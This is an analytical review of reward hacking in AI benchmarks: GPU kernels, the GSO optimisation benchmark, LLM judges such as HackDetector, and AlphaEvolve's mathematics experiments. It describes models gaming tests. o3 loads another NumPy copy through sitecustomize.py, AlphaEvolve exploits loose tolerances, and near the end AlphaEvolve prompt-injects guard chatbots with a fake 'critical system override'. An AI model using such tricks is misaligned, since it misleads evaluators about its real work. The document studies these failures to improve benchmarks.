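The two cleared kernels are specialised for the input shapes in the test. The judges flagged them because they were instructed to check whether a kernel would be correct for arbitrary inputs, including shapes outside the test. The researchers' rule allows kernels to rely on the test shapes, so the instructions caused both false alarms. A judge might still hesitate over the transformer kernel, because the reference program defaults to 512 steps and only the test configuration lowers this to 128.

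This left four hacks, or 0.9% of the 453 kernels. The appendix still gives the uncorrected count of six residual hacks, or 1.3%, and its key finding describes how all six exploit the benchmark's configuration.

### A cumulative product that stops at zero

A cumulative product multiplies a row of numbers from left to right and records each result, so 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 becomes 0.5, 0.2, 0.1. The test has 32,768 rows of 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of such a number averages −1, so the product typically shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 at each step. FP32 cannot hold a positive number smaller than about 10^−45, so the product rounds to zero after roughly 104 steps, and more than 99% of the row is zeros.

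GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance, multiplies along each row, and stops when the product is exactly zero. Claude wrongly objected that the kernel would leave incorrect zeros at the end of a row if the inputs were 1 or larger. Such inputs never bring the product to zero, so the kernel never stops early. For 2, 3, 4 it correctly returns 2, 6, 24. For 2, 0, 5 it stops at the second number and returns 2, 0, 0, which is also correct because zero times any finite number is zero.

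GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, raised a correct but much narrower objection. If an infinity comes after the zero, the reference program multiplies zero by infinity and gets NaN, the code for an undefined result. A NaN later in the row has the same effect. In both cases, the kernel has already stopped and leaves zeros.

That is a weak reason for calling the kernel a genuine hack. The diagonal-matrix shortcut has the same fault. The reference program multiplies the off-diagonal zeros by the other matrix, so an infinity in that matrix would produce NaN, while the shortcut skips those multiplications. The researchers also excused most of the 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged. Those kernels differed from the reference on NaNs or other edge cases, which the paper does not regard as intentional exploitation.

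The kernel's speed is a better reason for doubt. The kernel gives the right answer for all finite inputs but saves time only when the products reach zero early, much like the sorting program that checks for small numbers before using counting sort. On rows whose products never reach zero, it must process all 32,768 numbers one after another. The speed-up is a disputed gain, and timing the kernel on such rows would help settle the dispute.

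The hidden tests probably never ran the kernel on growing products. The paper says the products vanish under all four multipliers, but the multiplier 3 gives numbers between 0 and 3, whose average logarithm is ln 3 − 1, or about +0.1. The products then typically grow, and exceed the largest FP32 number after about 900 steps. According to a footnote, the researchers dropped the multiplier 3 for a "Problem 90" because the reference program produced infinities, NaNs or errors. The footnote doesn't give the problem's level, but the cumulative product is Problem 90 at Level 1 and would behave this way.

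The number of hacks depends heavily on how much weight such edge cases get. The researchers did not count the eight kernels that only Claude flagged, which used incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions and passed because their errors stayed within the tolerance. If a hack is any kernel that passes despite being wrong for some finite input, the count excludes the cumulative product and includes these eight, for a total of 11. If differences on NaNs also count, the total could reach 46, or about 10%.

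### A wrong average and a missing edge case

The hinge-loss kernel computes a different quantity from the reference program. The inputs are a 32,768 by 32,768 table of predictions and a list of 32,768 labels, each 1 or −1. The task is to compute 1 − *p* × *t* for every prediction *p* and its label *t*, replace negative results with zero, and average all the results. The reference program matches each label with a column of the table, but Kimi's kernel matches it with a row.

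The difference is obvious in a small table. If both rows contain the predictions 0.9 and 0.1 and the labels are 1 and −1, the reference program returns 0.6 and the kernel returns 1.0. In the test, both programs average about a billion random terms, so their answers typically differ by only about 0.00001, well within the tolerance of about 0.002. METR had named loss functions among the operations whose results barely depend on the random input when the input is large, so this weakness was known in 2025.

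The kernel should fail, but it is less clearly an exploit. The wrong index hardly saves any work. According to Claude's assessment, the kernel avoids storing an intermediate table of a billion numbers, and a kernel with the right index could do the same. The mistake is also easy to make. The test creates one label per example in the batch, and each row is an example, so a hinge loss would normally match labels with rows. The kernel may well compute what the task's author intended. The reference program matches labels with columns because PyTorch aligns a list with the last dimension of a table, and it runs without an error only because the table is square.

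The appendix gives two incompatible explanations of the case. The case study correctly says that the kernel passed because of averaging. The later discussion says the model exploited its knowledge that the inputs were positive, but the kernel also passed when the inputs were negated.

The NetVLAD kernel, by contrast, is right on almost every input. NetVLAD describes an image with 32 vectors, one per cluster. It scales each to length 1, joins them into one long vector and scales that to length 1 as well. Joining 32 vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √32, so Gemini's kernel divides by √32 without measuring the length. This fails only if one of the vectors is zero or too close to zero to be scaled to length 1. The paper's discussion says the model hard-coded the constant from its knowledge of the test, but the printed code calculates the square root from the number of clusters, so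 it works for any number of them. An engineer reviewing this kernel would probably ask for a check for zero vectors and then accept it.

The paper calls the last of the four hacks borderline. The hack involves a neural network that processes a sequence of 512 steps. If the caller supplies no starting state, the reference program draws one at random, so two runs of the reference program give slightly different answers. Claude Sonnet's kernel starts from zeros instead, which is PyTorch's default for this type of network. After 512 steps, the starting state has almost no influence on the output.

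To fix this, the researchers had the models write new kernels for these four problems without seeing the test inputs or the configuration, and none of the shortcuts reappeared. They did this only for these four because someone has to describe each problem's input dimensions by hand, in enough detail that the model knows how they fit together. For the hinge loss, the model could have learned from such a description alone to match labels with columns, so the corrected kernel doesn't prove that the first one was an exploit.

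## Speed-ups to real software that pass the tests: the GSO benchmark

A GPU kernel does one calculation, while a library such as NumPy, which scientific Python programs use for arithmetic on arrays, does hundreds. Its users rely on behaviour that no test covers, so an agent can speed up the library, pass every test and still break somebody's program.

### How GSO scores a patch

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 102 tasks from ten open-source code bases. NumPy and the data library pandas supply 70 of them. A language model searched each project's history for changes by developers that made the software faster, and wrote tests to run on the old and new versions. The agent receives the code from before the developer's change and one of the tests, and must submit a patch (a set of edits to the code).

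The scoring code runs all the tests for the task, checks the outputs and compares the agent's patch with the developer's. For each test it computes

s = time with the expert's patch / time with the agent's patch

and combines the *n* results in a harmonic mean:

S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The agent succeeds if every output is correct and S is at least 0.95. The harmonic mean prevents one very large speed-up from offsetting slow results on other tests. If a patch is 1,000 times as fast as the expert's on one test and a tenth as fast on another, the geometric mean is 10 but the harmonic mean is only 0.2.

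The agents' prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reprints, also required them to keep the repository "functionally equivalent to the original" and to make general improvements instead of tuning the code to the test inputs.

In the first results, from May 2025, every model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks. Agents often wrote fast paths for the particular inputs they had seen, and the other tests caught these. A few agents legitimately beat the expert developer. On one image-processing task, the developer had only added a simple check, while OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the file reader to read only the essential metadata instead of decompressing whole frames.

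The expert's patch is a less reliable baseline than it seems. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-ran the expert patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. To be included in GSO, a task needed an expert patch that made the tests about 1.2 times as fast, but only 39 of the 102 patches met that standard in every run. Shetty and colleagues had found that scores relative to the expert stay consistent across machines, but a patch near the 95% threshold could still pass on one machine and fail on another.

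### What HackDetector found in 2025

Shetty and Jain (2025) released HackDetector, an LLM judge for patches that pass the tests, on 3 November 2025. It receives the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric that defines what counts as an improvement and what counts as gaming. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, reviews this material K separate times and gives a verdict with reasons each time. HackDetector adopts the majority verdict and uses its share of the votes as a measure of confidence.

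Voting helps with random errors but makes consistent ones worse. If each of five votes is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But on a patch where each vote is right only 40% of the time, because the rubric favors the wrong verdict, the majority is right 32% of the time.

Shetty and Jain tuned the judge and the rubric by checking hundreds of the judge's detections by hand. That would expose false alarms but not the exploits the judge missed.

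They then ran HackDetector on recent models' attempts, including those that had failed the tests. On average, it classed 30% of attempts as hacks. Hacks that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, and up to 30% for reasoning models such as o3. Most of these failed the speed requirement, because crude tricks rarely match an expert's speed-up. The remaining hacks, 1 to 5% of attempts, would have counted as successes.

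That remainder was enough to move o3 from second place to sixth on the leaderboard. Each task is worth about one percentage point, and GPT-5's official score of 6.9% equals seven tasks, so a model that loses two or three could fall several places.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter update (2025), and Chen and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 41.2% as of April 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, without stating whether these scores exclude detected hacks. If the remainder is still 1 to 5%, it now distorts the leading scores much less. It may also have shrunk. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

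SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark, uses a fixed rule to detect programs that inspect what is calling them and behave differently when they are being timed. *PerfAgent* (2026) found that this rule alone missed common exploits that GSO's judge was better at catching.

### How o3 switched to another copy of NumPy

One of o3's tasks was to speed up a NumPy function, in1d, that checks which elements of one array also occur in another. The agent added a file called sitecustomize.py, which Python runs whenever it starts. The file removed the repository's copy of NumPy from Python's library search path, loaded another copy already on the machine, and replaced that copy's in1d with a faster version.

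The tests then measured the other copy. The code o3 had been asked to improve never ran, so this is an exploit under any of the five tests. The replacement function may well have been a real improvement. If o3 had put it into the repository's own in1d, it could have earned a legitimate gain.

### GPT-5's table of exponentials

The second patch is harder to classify. GPT-5 had to speed up NumPy's exp function, which raises the constant *e* to a given power. The patch replaced exp, as soon as a program loaded NumPy, with a Python function that works as follows:

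1. If the input is in half precision and the caller has set no special options, look up the answer in a table.
2. If the table does not exist yet, build it first.
3. In every other case, call the original exp.

The table that Shetty and Jain call a cheat sheet has an entry for every possible half-precision input, not just the ones in the test. Half precision stores each number in 16 bits, so there are only 2^16, or 65,536, possible inputs, including infinity and the codes for undefined results. The table takes up 128 kilobytes. The patch computes each entry with NumPy's own exp in 32-bit precision and then rounds it to 16 bits.

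Held-out tests exposed the fake C compiler in SpecBench, but they could not expose this table because it has an answer for every half-precision input. Programmers have long used complete tables to save time, and *EvilGenie* warns that precomputing difficult cases can look like hard-coding the tests. However, the first call computes 65,536 exponentials to fill the table, so a program that needs only a thousand of them would probably run slower.

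Shetty and Jain reject the patch because it speeds up only the half-precision, default-option calls that some tests make, and because it drops the rest of a NumPy function's normal behaviour. The first reason is weak, since the expert's patch also sped up only half precision. However, the expert improved the built-in operation itself, which helped calls with other options too.

The second reason is sound. NumPy's exp is an object with its own methods, and a program that uses one of them, such as exp.at, would now crash. Given a half-precision column from pandas, the original exp returns a column with its row labels, while the new function returns only the numbers. Building the table also computes exponentials too large to store, so the first call can produce an overflow warning even if the user's numbers are small. Calls in the more common 32-bit and 64-bit formats now pass through an extra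 layer of Python, which slows them down on small arrays.

The patch thus breaks the rule about functional equivalence, and GSO is right not to count it as a success. But calling it "classic reward gaming" goes too far, because the table is a legitimate optimisation that GPT-5 installed badly. A maintainer could keep it by moving it inside the original function. The GSO leaderboard lists memoization (storing answers for reuse) as its first example of a deceptive optimisation. A judge who takes that literally would reject the table no matter how well an agent installed it.

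A patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the opposite fault: its code is tidy but can return wrong answers. The task was to speed up a library that fetches rows of data by number. If the numbers are consecutive, the library can take a single slice, which is about 100 times as fast. The expert's patch checks every number, while Claude's checks only the first, middle and last. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes Claude's check, so the user gets row 3 instead of row 7, with no error message. GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random numbers, which almost never trigger the fault. HackDetector classifies this patch as a hack too, though a hurried engineer could make the same mistake in good faith.

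### Where LLM judges go wrong

*EvilGenie* measured how judges perform on clear and unclear cases. It took 154 hard programming problems and set aside nine as ambiguous, because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. In one of these, the agent must find any pair of numbers that meets a condition. For the input 1, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1), so an agent that solves the problem will fail unless it copies the expected answer.

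| Judge | Errors on 290 unambiguous submissions | Errors on 18 ambiguous submissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 4 |

Exploits were also more common among the ambiguous submissions, with agents hard-coding answers in seven of those 18 and in only four of the other 290. These numbers are small. The researchers also assumed that nearly all the submissions no detector had flagged were honest, so they would have missed an exploit that fooled every detector.

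Held-out tests did not settle the unclear cases. Of the fourteen submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were exploits, three were partial solutions that relied on rules of thumb, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or did not handle a special case.

GPT-5 missed two exploits because the judges in this study were not given the tests. The agents had written wrong code to match a wrong expected answer in the tests, which looked like an honest mistake. HackDetector is given the tests, so it should do better on such cases. But *EvilGenie* suggests that contest problems are much easier to judge than large code bases. A second judge may not help much, since the two in the kernel audit seldom flagged the same kernels.

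Another difficulty is that HackDetector compares each patch with the expert's, and a good patch may look nothing like it. Chen and colleagues studied tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency where no public submission had matched the expert's speed. In 32 of these tasks, the best submission used a different kind of optimisation from the expert's, and 11 of those submissions still reached at least 90% of the expert's speed-up.

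### An illustration with 1,000 high scores

This example uses invented numbers to show how a judge can be accurate on clear cases and still accept many exploits. Suppose agents produce 1,000 high scores, of which 900 are clearly honest, 40 are clear exploits and 60 are disputed. Suppose also that a long investigation would find that half of the disputed scores are exploits.

At its normal threshold, the judge flags 95% of the clear exploits and 2% of the clearly honest programs, but it does no better than chance on the disputed programs. At a stricter threshold, it flags all the clear exploits, 6% of the clearly honest programs and 90% of the disputed ones.

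| | Number | Flagged at the normal threshold | Flagged at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly honest | 900 | 18 | 54 |
| Clear exploits | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Disputed, in fact exploits | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Disputed, in fact honest | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| **Exploits that slip through** | | **17** | **3** |
| **Honest programs lost** | | **33** | **81** |

Validating this judge on the clear cases alone would underestimate how often it misses exploits. On those cases it is 98% accurate and misses one exploit in 20. Across all cases, at the normal threshold, it misses 17 of 70 exploits, or about one in four, and 15 of those 17 are disputed.

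The strict threshold catches 14 more exploits but rejects 48 more legitimate programs, more than three for each extra exploit caught. It rejects 27 of the 30 legitimate programs in the disputed group, where new methods are most likely.

*RH-Detect* (2026) measured widely different false-alarm rates for judges at the same threshold: 2.2% and 3.5% for two models, and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. At 35.3%, a judge would reject about 318 of the 900 clearly honest programs. Tightening checks by other means also risks rejecting honest programs, so Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, try an honest solution against each repaired check before they keep it.

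A clearer rule can reduce both kinds of error at once. For GSO, such a rule might allow a table that covers every possible input if the function keeps all its other behaviour. Suppose clearer rules settled half of the disputed cases, 15 exploits and 15 honest programs, and the judge then handled these as well as other clear cases. At the normal threshold, the judge would miss about 10 exploits instead of 17 and reject about 26 honest programs instead of 33.

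When no rule settles whether a program is an exploit, a benchmark can report how many cases remain undecided. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this for runs where its checks reached no verdict, and puts one Gemini model's true rate of gaming between 25.8% and 54.6%. In the example above, leaving all 60 disputed programs undecided would put the share of exploits between 4% and 10%. HackDetector's 30% figure has no such range.

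In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a single expert review suspicious speed-ups in larger programs. They consider the line between valid specialisation and exploitation "genuinely case-by-case". When they rejected a result, they added explicit prohibitions to the task description and ran the agent again. On an equation-solving task, agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had both produced the expected answers without solving anything. Under the stricter description, the GPT-5.5 agent made the program 13.1 times as fast by legitimate means, while the Kimi agent achieved no speed-up.

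## AlphaEvolve in mathematics: loopholes, real constructions and a logic puzzle

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary code search, found exploits even in mathematics, because scoring code often checks only a numerical approximation of the problem. A mathematical problem can usually be stated in a sentence or two, so a construction either meets its conditions or doesn't, whereas disputes over software often depend on what users need, which nobody has written down in full.

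Georgiev and three colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known answer in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, another of the four, thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months; AlphaEvolve took a day or two. The researchers also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in their scoring code, and how they fixed the code.

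### Polygon corners that nearly coincide

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. To answer no, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The first scoring code treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the code counted their distances as equal.

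This works so well because the difference between the distances shrinks with the square of the spacing between the corners. Suppose four corners stand in a row, each a distance *s* from the next, and another corner faces the middle of the row from a distance of 1. By Pythagoras, the two inner corners are about 1 + 0.125*s*² from it and the two outer ones about 1 + 1.125*s*², a difference of about *s*². If *s* is 0.00001, the distances differ by a ten-billionth, and a check with a tolerance of one billionth accepts them as equal.

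Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score by scaling every polygon to the same overall width and dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, *s*. The error in the row shrinks in proportion to *s*², so dividing by *s*² gives the same result however small *s* is, while dividing by *s* would still reward AlphaEvolve for moving the points closer together. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

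### Conditions tested only at sample points

Many of the problems ask for a function that is never negative over some range. Scoring code can test only finitely many points in that range. The function (*x* − 0.5)² − 0.01, for example, is positive at every whole number but negative between 0.4 and 0.6. More closely spaced points would catch this dip but could miss a narrower one. If a dip improves the score, an evolutionary search will tend to find one that fits between the test points.

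Numerical integration has a similar weakness. In the first problem of the project, the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their code estimated the areas under curves. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. For example, a spike 1,000 high and 0.0001 wide has an area of 0.1. If code samples every 0.01 and one sample lands on the spike, it will estimate the area as 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width, because a computer can add up their areas without estimating what happens between samples.

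Exact arithmetic removes another source of error, rounding. A program that calculates with fractions gets exactly 3/10 for 0.1 + 0.2, which ordinary computer arithmetic does not. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the researchers wrote a fast verifier that uses rounded numbers, which they call leaky, and a slower one that uses fractions. Using the slow one only on the winner would keep a false record out of the paper, but the search might already have spent hours deriving new programs from one that exploited the fast verifier.

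A checker that accepts only fractions can also exclude genuine constructions. It will never accept an equilateral triangle in the plane, because no such triangle has corners with coordinates that are all fractions. Georgiev and colleagues faced this limit in a problem about points and lines. They kept the points on a whole-number grid so that the code could decide exactly whether a line passed through a point, and they acknowledge that some arrangements cannot exist on such a grid.

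Interval arithmetic is safe without requiring fractions, because the program calculates with ranges that are certain to contain the true value. If *x* is anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8, then *x* − 0.5 is between 0.2 and 0.3 and its square is between 0.04 and 0.09, so the function above is between 0.03 and 0.08. This proves that the function is positive over the whole interval, not only at a few points.

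The method errs towards rejection. For example, the function *x*² − *x* + 0.3 never falls below 0.05. But for *x* between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *x*² between 0 and 1 and −*x* between −1 and 0, which gives a range from −0.7 to 1.3 and so doesn't prove that the function is positive. Cutting the interval into 25 equal pieces and checking each one separately does prove it. A false rejection like this takes extra computing time, and a programmer can correct it by using smaller pieces.

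A tolerance is also safe if a theorem guarantees an exact solution near the approximate one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, beating the previous record of 592. The spheres in its solution could overlap very slightly, but the researchers could prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby if the error is below about 10^−20. They had no such proof for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere whose average matches the average over the whole sphere for a family of polynomials, but they accepted errors below 10^−8. They list several of these designs as improvements on the literature, but their other description, "high-precision candidates", is more accurate until the designs are certified. They leave that certification to future work.

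### A sofa that could pass through walls

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations. The scoring code started with a sofa that filled the corridor, then cut off every part that would leave the corridor along the path. If the code had checked only the listed positions, a path with large jumps between them could have taken the sofa through a wall.

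The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the whole time. For example, if no part of the sofa moves more than 0.001 between consecutive listed positions, a part that is more than 0.001 from the walls at every listed position cannot touch a wall in between. This rule would also discard a thin strip that may well have stayed inside.

In a three-dimensional version, with one turn to the side and one upwards, Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's sofa at 1.84 but can prove only that it is at least 1.81. The two earlier candidates had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77, so the new sofa is larger even by its proven volume. If an earlier candidate had a volume of 1.82, scoring by proven volume would have rejected AlphaEvolve's sofa even though it was probably larger. In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the area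 of Gerver's sofa, 2.2195, which Jineon Baek proved in 2024 to be the largest possible.

### An area smaller than the proved minimum

Scoring code can be wrong even if every object it measures is genuine. One problem concerned graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs of dots joined by a line, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had proved the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density, and the researchers wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve would rediscover this curve.

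AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs. The scoring code plotted each one as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the one under Razborov's curve.

The straight lines caused the problem. A graph with edge density 1/2 can be triangle-free, and one with edge density 2/3 must have a triangle density of at least 2/9. Halfway between, at edge density 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111. The true curve bulges above the line, and Razborov's formula gives a minimum of about 0.119 there. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

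Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with a bound they could prove. Removing edges from a graph cannot create triangles, and adding edges raises the triangle density at most three times as fast as the edge density. The denser of the two graphs therefore shows that a triangle density of 2/9 is achievable at an edge density of 7/12, and the sparser one shows that 3 × 1/12, or 0.25, is achievable. The new score used the lower value, 0.222, which is far above the true minimum. Adding more graphs brings the bound down towards the true curve but never below it. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the right answer.

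The researchers noticed the mistake quickly because they knew the optimum. In an open problem, the same score would have looked like a discovery.

### Two constructions that hold up

Among the real finds is a construction for the Kakeya problem in a finite grid. The grid has *p* points along each of three directions, where *p* is a prime number, and lines that leave on one side come back in on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to build one with as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve's set has

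*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points. That is 53 of the 125 points for *p* = 5, and 697 of 2,197 for *p* = 13.

AlphaEvolve's score was an average over many primes, which guarantees nothing about untested primes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so believing the result doesn't require trusting the scoring code, Deep Think or AlphaProof. The gain is slight. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, and its creators had not worked out the smaller remainder.

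The researchers could not repeat this in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. They therefore checked the proof by hand. They also found that other mathematicians had already published most of the construction, in a paper AlphaEvolve had not been given. Even after a construction is proved to work, someone has to search the literature to find out whether it is new.

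AlphaEvolve's best-known find, from its launch in May 2025, is a scheme for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's method for 2 by 2 matrices twice takes 7 × 7, or 49. Such a scheme is a finite list of coefficients, so a computer can multiply it out and compare the result with the definition of a matrix product in 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096, exact comparisons. Passing all of them proves the scheme correct, so an exploit could not pass this check.

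### Correct answers to another question

Even so, whether 48 was a record depends on the purpose. Shmuel Winograd had shown in 1968 how to save multiplications with the identity

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

Each of the 16 numbers in a 4 by 4 product needs two multiplications of the bracketed kind, which makes 32. Calculating the terms to subtract takes two multiplications for each row of the first matrix and two for each column of the second, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

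Winograd's identity works only if *a*₂*b*₂ equals *b*₂*a*₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices. AlphaEvolve's scheme doesn't need this condition, so a program can cut a huge matrix into 16 blocks, apply the scheme to the blocks, and repeat the process inside each block. For that use, going from 49 multiplications to 48 was an advance. For multiplying two small matrices of numbers once, a scheme with 48 multiplications had been known for more than fifty years. Both schemes are provably correct, but a user can't learn from either proof which purpose matters.

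The tiling program has a more serious gap between what it does and what the researchers asked for. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that could cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A simple arrangement on an *n* by *n* grid takes 2*n* − 2 tiles, or 4,048 for this grid. The minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, rounded up if necessary, which gives 2,112.

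Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to write a program for every size *n* but scored it only on perfect squares. Only 45 of the sizes up to 2025 are perfect squares, so the other 1,980 did not affect the score. AlphaEvolve found programs that give the best tiling for every perfect square. The researchers plot one program's results for other sizes, and these are sometimes optimal and sometimes not.

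A test on those other sizes would expose a gap in the program. "Reward hacking" doesn't describe it well, though several studies use that label for gaps of this sort. The program is right for 2025, the size in the contest problem, and the researchers concede that they rewarded AlphaEvolve only for perfect squares. The result is a legitimate gain on the contest problem, but it doesn't fully answer the prompt. Even a flawless Lean proof that the tilings are valid and optimal for perfect squares would not close that gap.

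People therefore still have to read the statement that the computer has checked, even if they skip the proof. This now matters in practice. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the next day that some had Lean certificates, but that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

In one of the 67 problems, the researchers had to decide what counted as a correct calculation. The goal is to choose a set of *N* numbers so that the list of distinct sums of two of them and the list of distinct products are both short, as measured by the longer list. In arithmetic that wraps around at a prime *p*, with *N* close to the square root of *p*, the best known constructions give a length of about *N*^(3/2). AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better for primes around a billion.

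The sets were real and the counts were right, but the problem is about what happens as *N* grows without limit. Georgiev and colleagues traced the gain to the small size of the sets and to features of the construction that become negligible as *N* grows, so they did not announce an improvement. The known formulas for such sets contain log log *N*, which grows very slowly. It is about 2.3 for *N* around 30,000, as here, and only 5.4 for a number with a hundred zeros. Larger tests would hardly have helped, since no computer will reach sizes at which the difference is obvious.

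### Three guards and three doors

Two further experiments put language models inside the scoring code. In the first, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identifies a hidden mathematical function. The program gained 1,000 units for each correct guess and lost 10 for each question it put to an "oracle", a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve eventually found ways of asking whether the function was periodic that made the oracle name the function at the start of its answer. The best programs got the oracle to do this as quickly as possible. The researchers then restricted the oracle to yes-or-no answers.

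The second experiment was a logic puzzle in the style of Raymond Smullyan. Three guards stand before three doors. One is an angel who always tells the truth, one is the devil, who always lies, and the third is a gatekeeper who tells the truth only if the question is about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door.

There are six possible orders for the guards and six for the prizes, which makes 36 arrangements. AlphaEvolve's program played all 36, and its score was the average prize it won. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

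The solution is a question that forces the truth out of everyone: "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" The devil has to lie about a lie, so the two lies cancel:

| Guard | Reply if the $110 is behind A | Reply if it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Angel | Would say yes, and admits it: yes | Would say no, and admits it: no |
| Devil | Would say no, and lies about it: yes | Would say yes, and lies about it: no |
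| Gatekeeper | Truthful both times: yes | Truthful both times: no |

If the answer is yes, the player opens Door A. Otherwise the player asks the same question about Door B, on which the gatekeeper lies twice, like the devil, and so again gives the right answer. A yes leads to Door B and a no to Door C. The player wins $110 in all 36 arrangements. (The gatekeeper's part assumes that a question about an answer about Door A is itself about Door A. If not, the gatekeeper would lie once and the reply would be wrong.)

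AlphaEvolve found this strategy within minutes, but it scored only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards could not reliably answer such a convoluted question. A wrong door is worth $50 on average, $60 less than the right one, so $83 corresponds to about 16 wrong doors out of 36. The scoring code marked down a perfect solution, which is the less visible of its two kinds of error.

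AlphaEvolve's notes identified the guards as the bottleneck, and it began to change the wording:

| Wording | Average prize | Wrong doors, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The truth-forcing question | $83 | 16 |
| The same question with its parts in another order | $93 | 10 |
| The same, after telling the guard to listen carefully and which prize it concerns | $94 | 10 |
| "Objective Fact-Check", then a plain question about the door | $96 | 8 |
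| A plain question, to be answered as if the guard were the angel | $98 | 7 |
| A made-up system error that requires the guard to act as an angel | $103 | 4 |
| A made-up "critical system override" that suspends the guard's personality | $110 | 0 |

The steps in the middle of the table may mean little. One game that ends at the empty door instead of the $110 lowers the average by about $3, so a single guard's reply could account for the rise from $94 to $96, or from $96 to $98. The overall rise from $83 to $110 is much too large for one reply to explain.

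Georgiev and colleagues classify the rewordings up to $94 as honest and those at $96 or more as manipulation. AlphaEvolve's notes support this distinction. Before the change, it proposed prompt injection (slipping a language model new instructions that displace its original ones) and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself".

The line can also be drawn without reading any notes, by working out what each wording would earn from guards who never forget their roles. The first three wordings would earn $110, because all of them are the truth-forcing question. The other four drop the nested question and ask directly where the prize is. A devil who stays in character will lie in reply, whatever the question claims about system errors. If the player puts both direct questions to the same guard, these are the doors that the player opens:

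| Guard | $110 behind A | $110 behind B | $110 behind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | A | B | C |
| Devil | B | A | A |
| Gatekeeper | A | C | B |

Four of the nine are right, so with $110 for those and an average of $50 for the rest, the direct question earns about $77, hardly more than guessing. The wording that scored a perfect $110 is therefore much worse at the puzzle than the one that scored $83. Trickery worked only when the guards broke the rules, and clarification made the rules easier for them to follow.

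The last four scores are exploits because the researchers had set a logic puzzle and used the chatbots only to act it out. No rule forbade the methods behind those scores, the player's stated aim was to make as much money as possible, and the guards really were cheap language models. If the task had been to extract information from three unreliable chatbots, the override would have been a fair answer, and the theoretical merits of the nested question would have been irrelevant.

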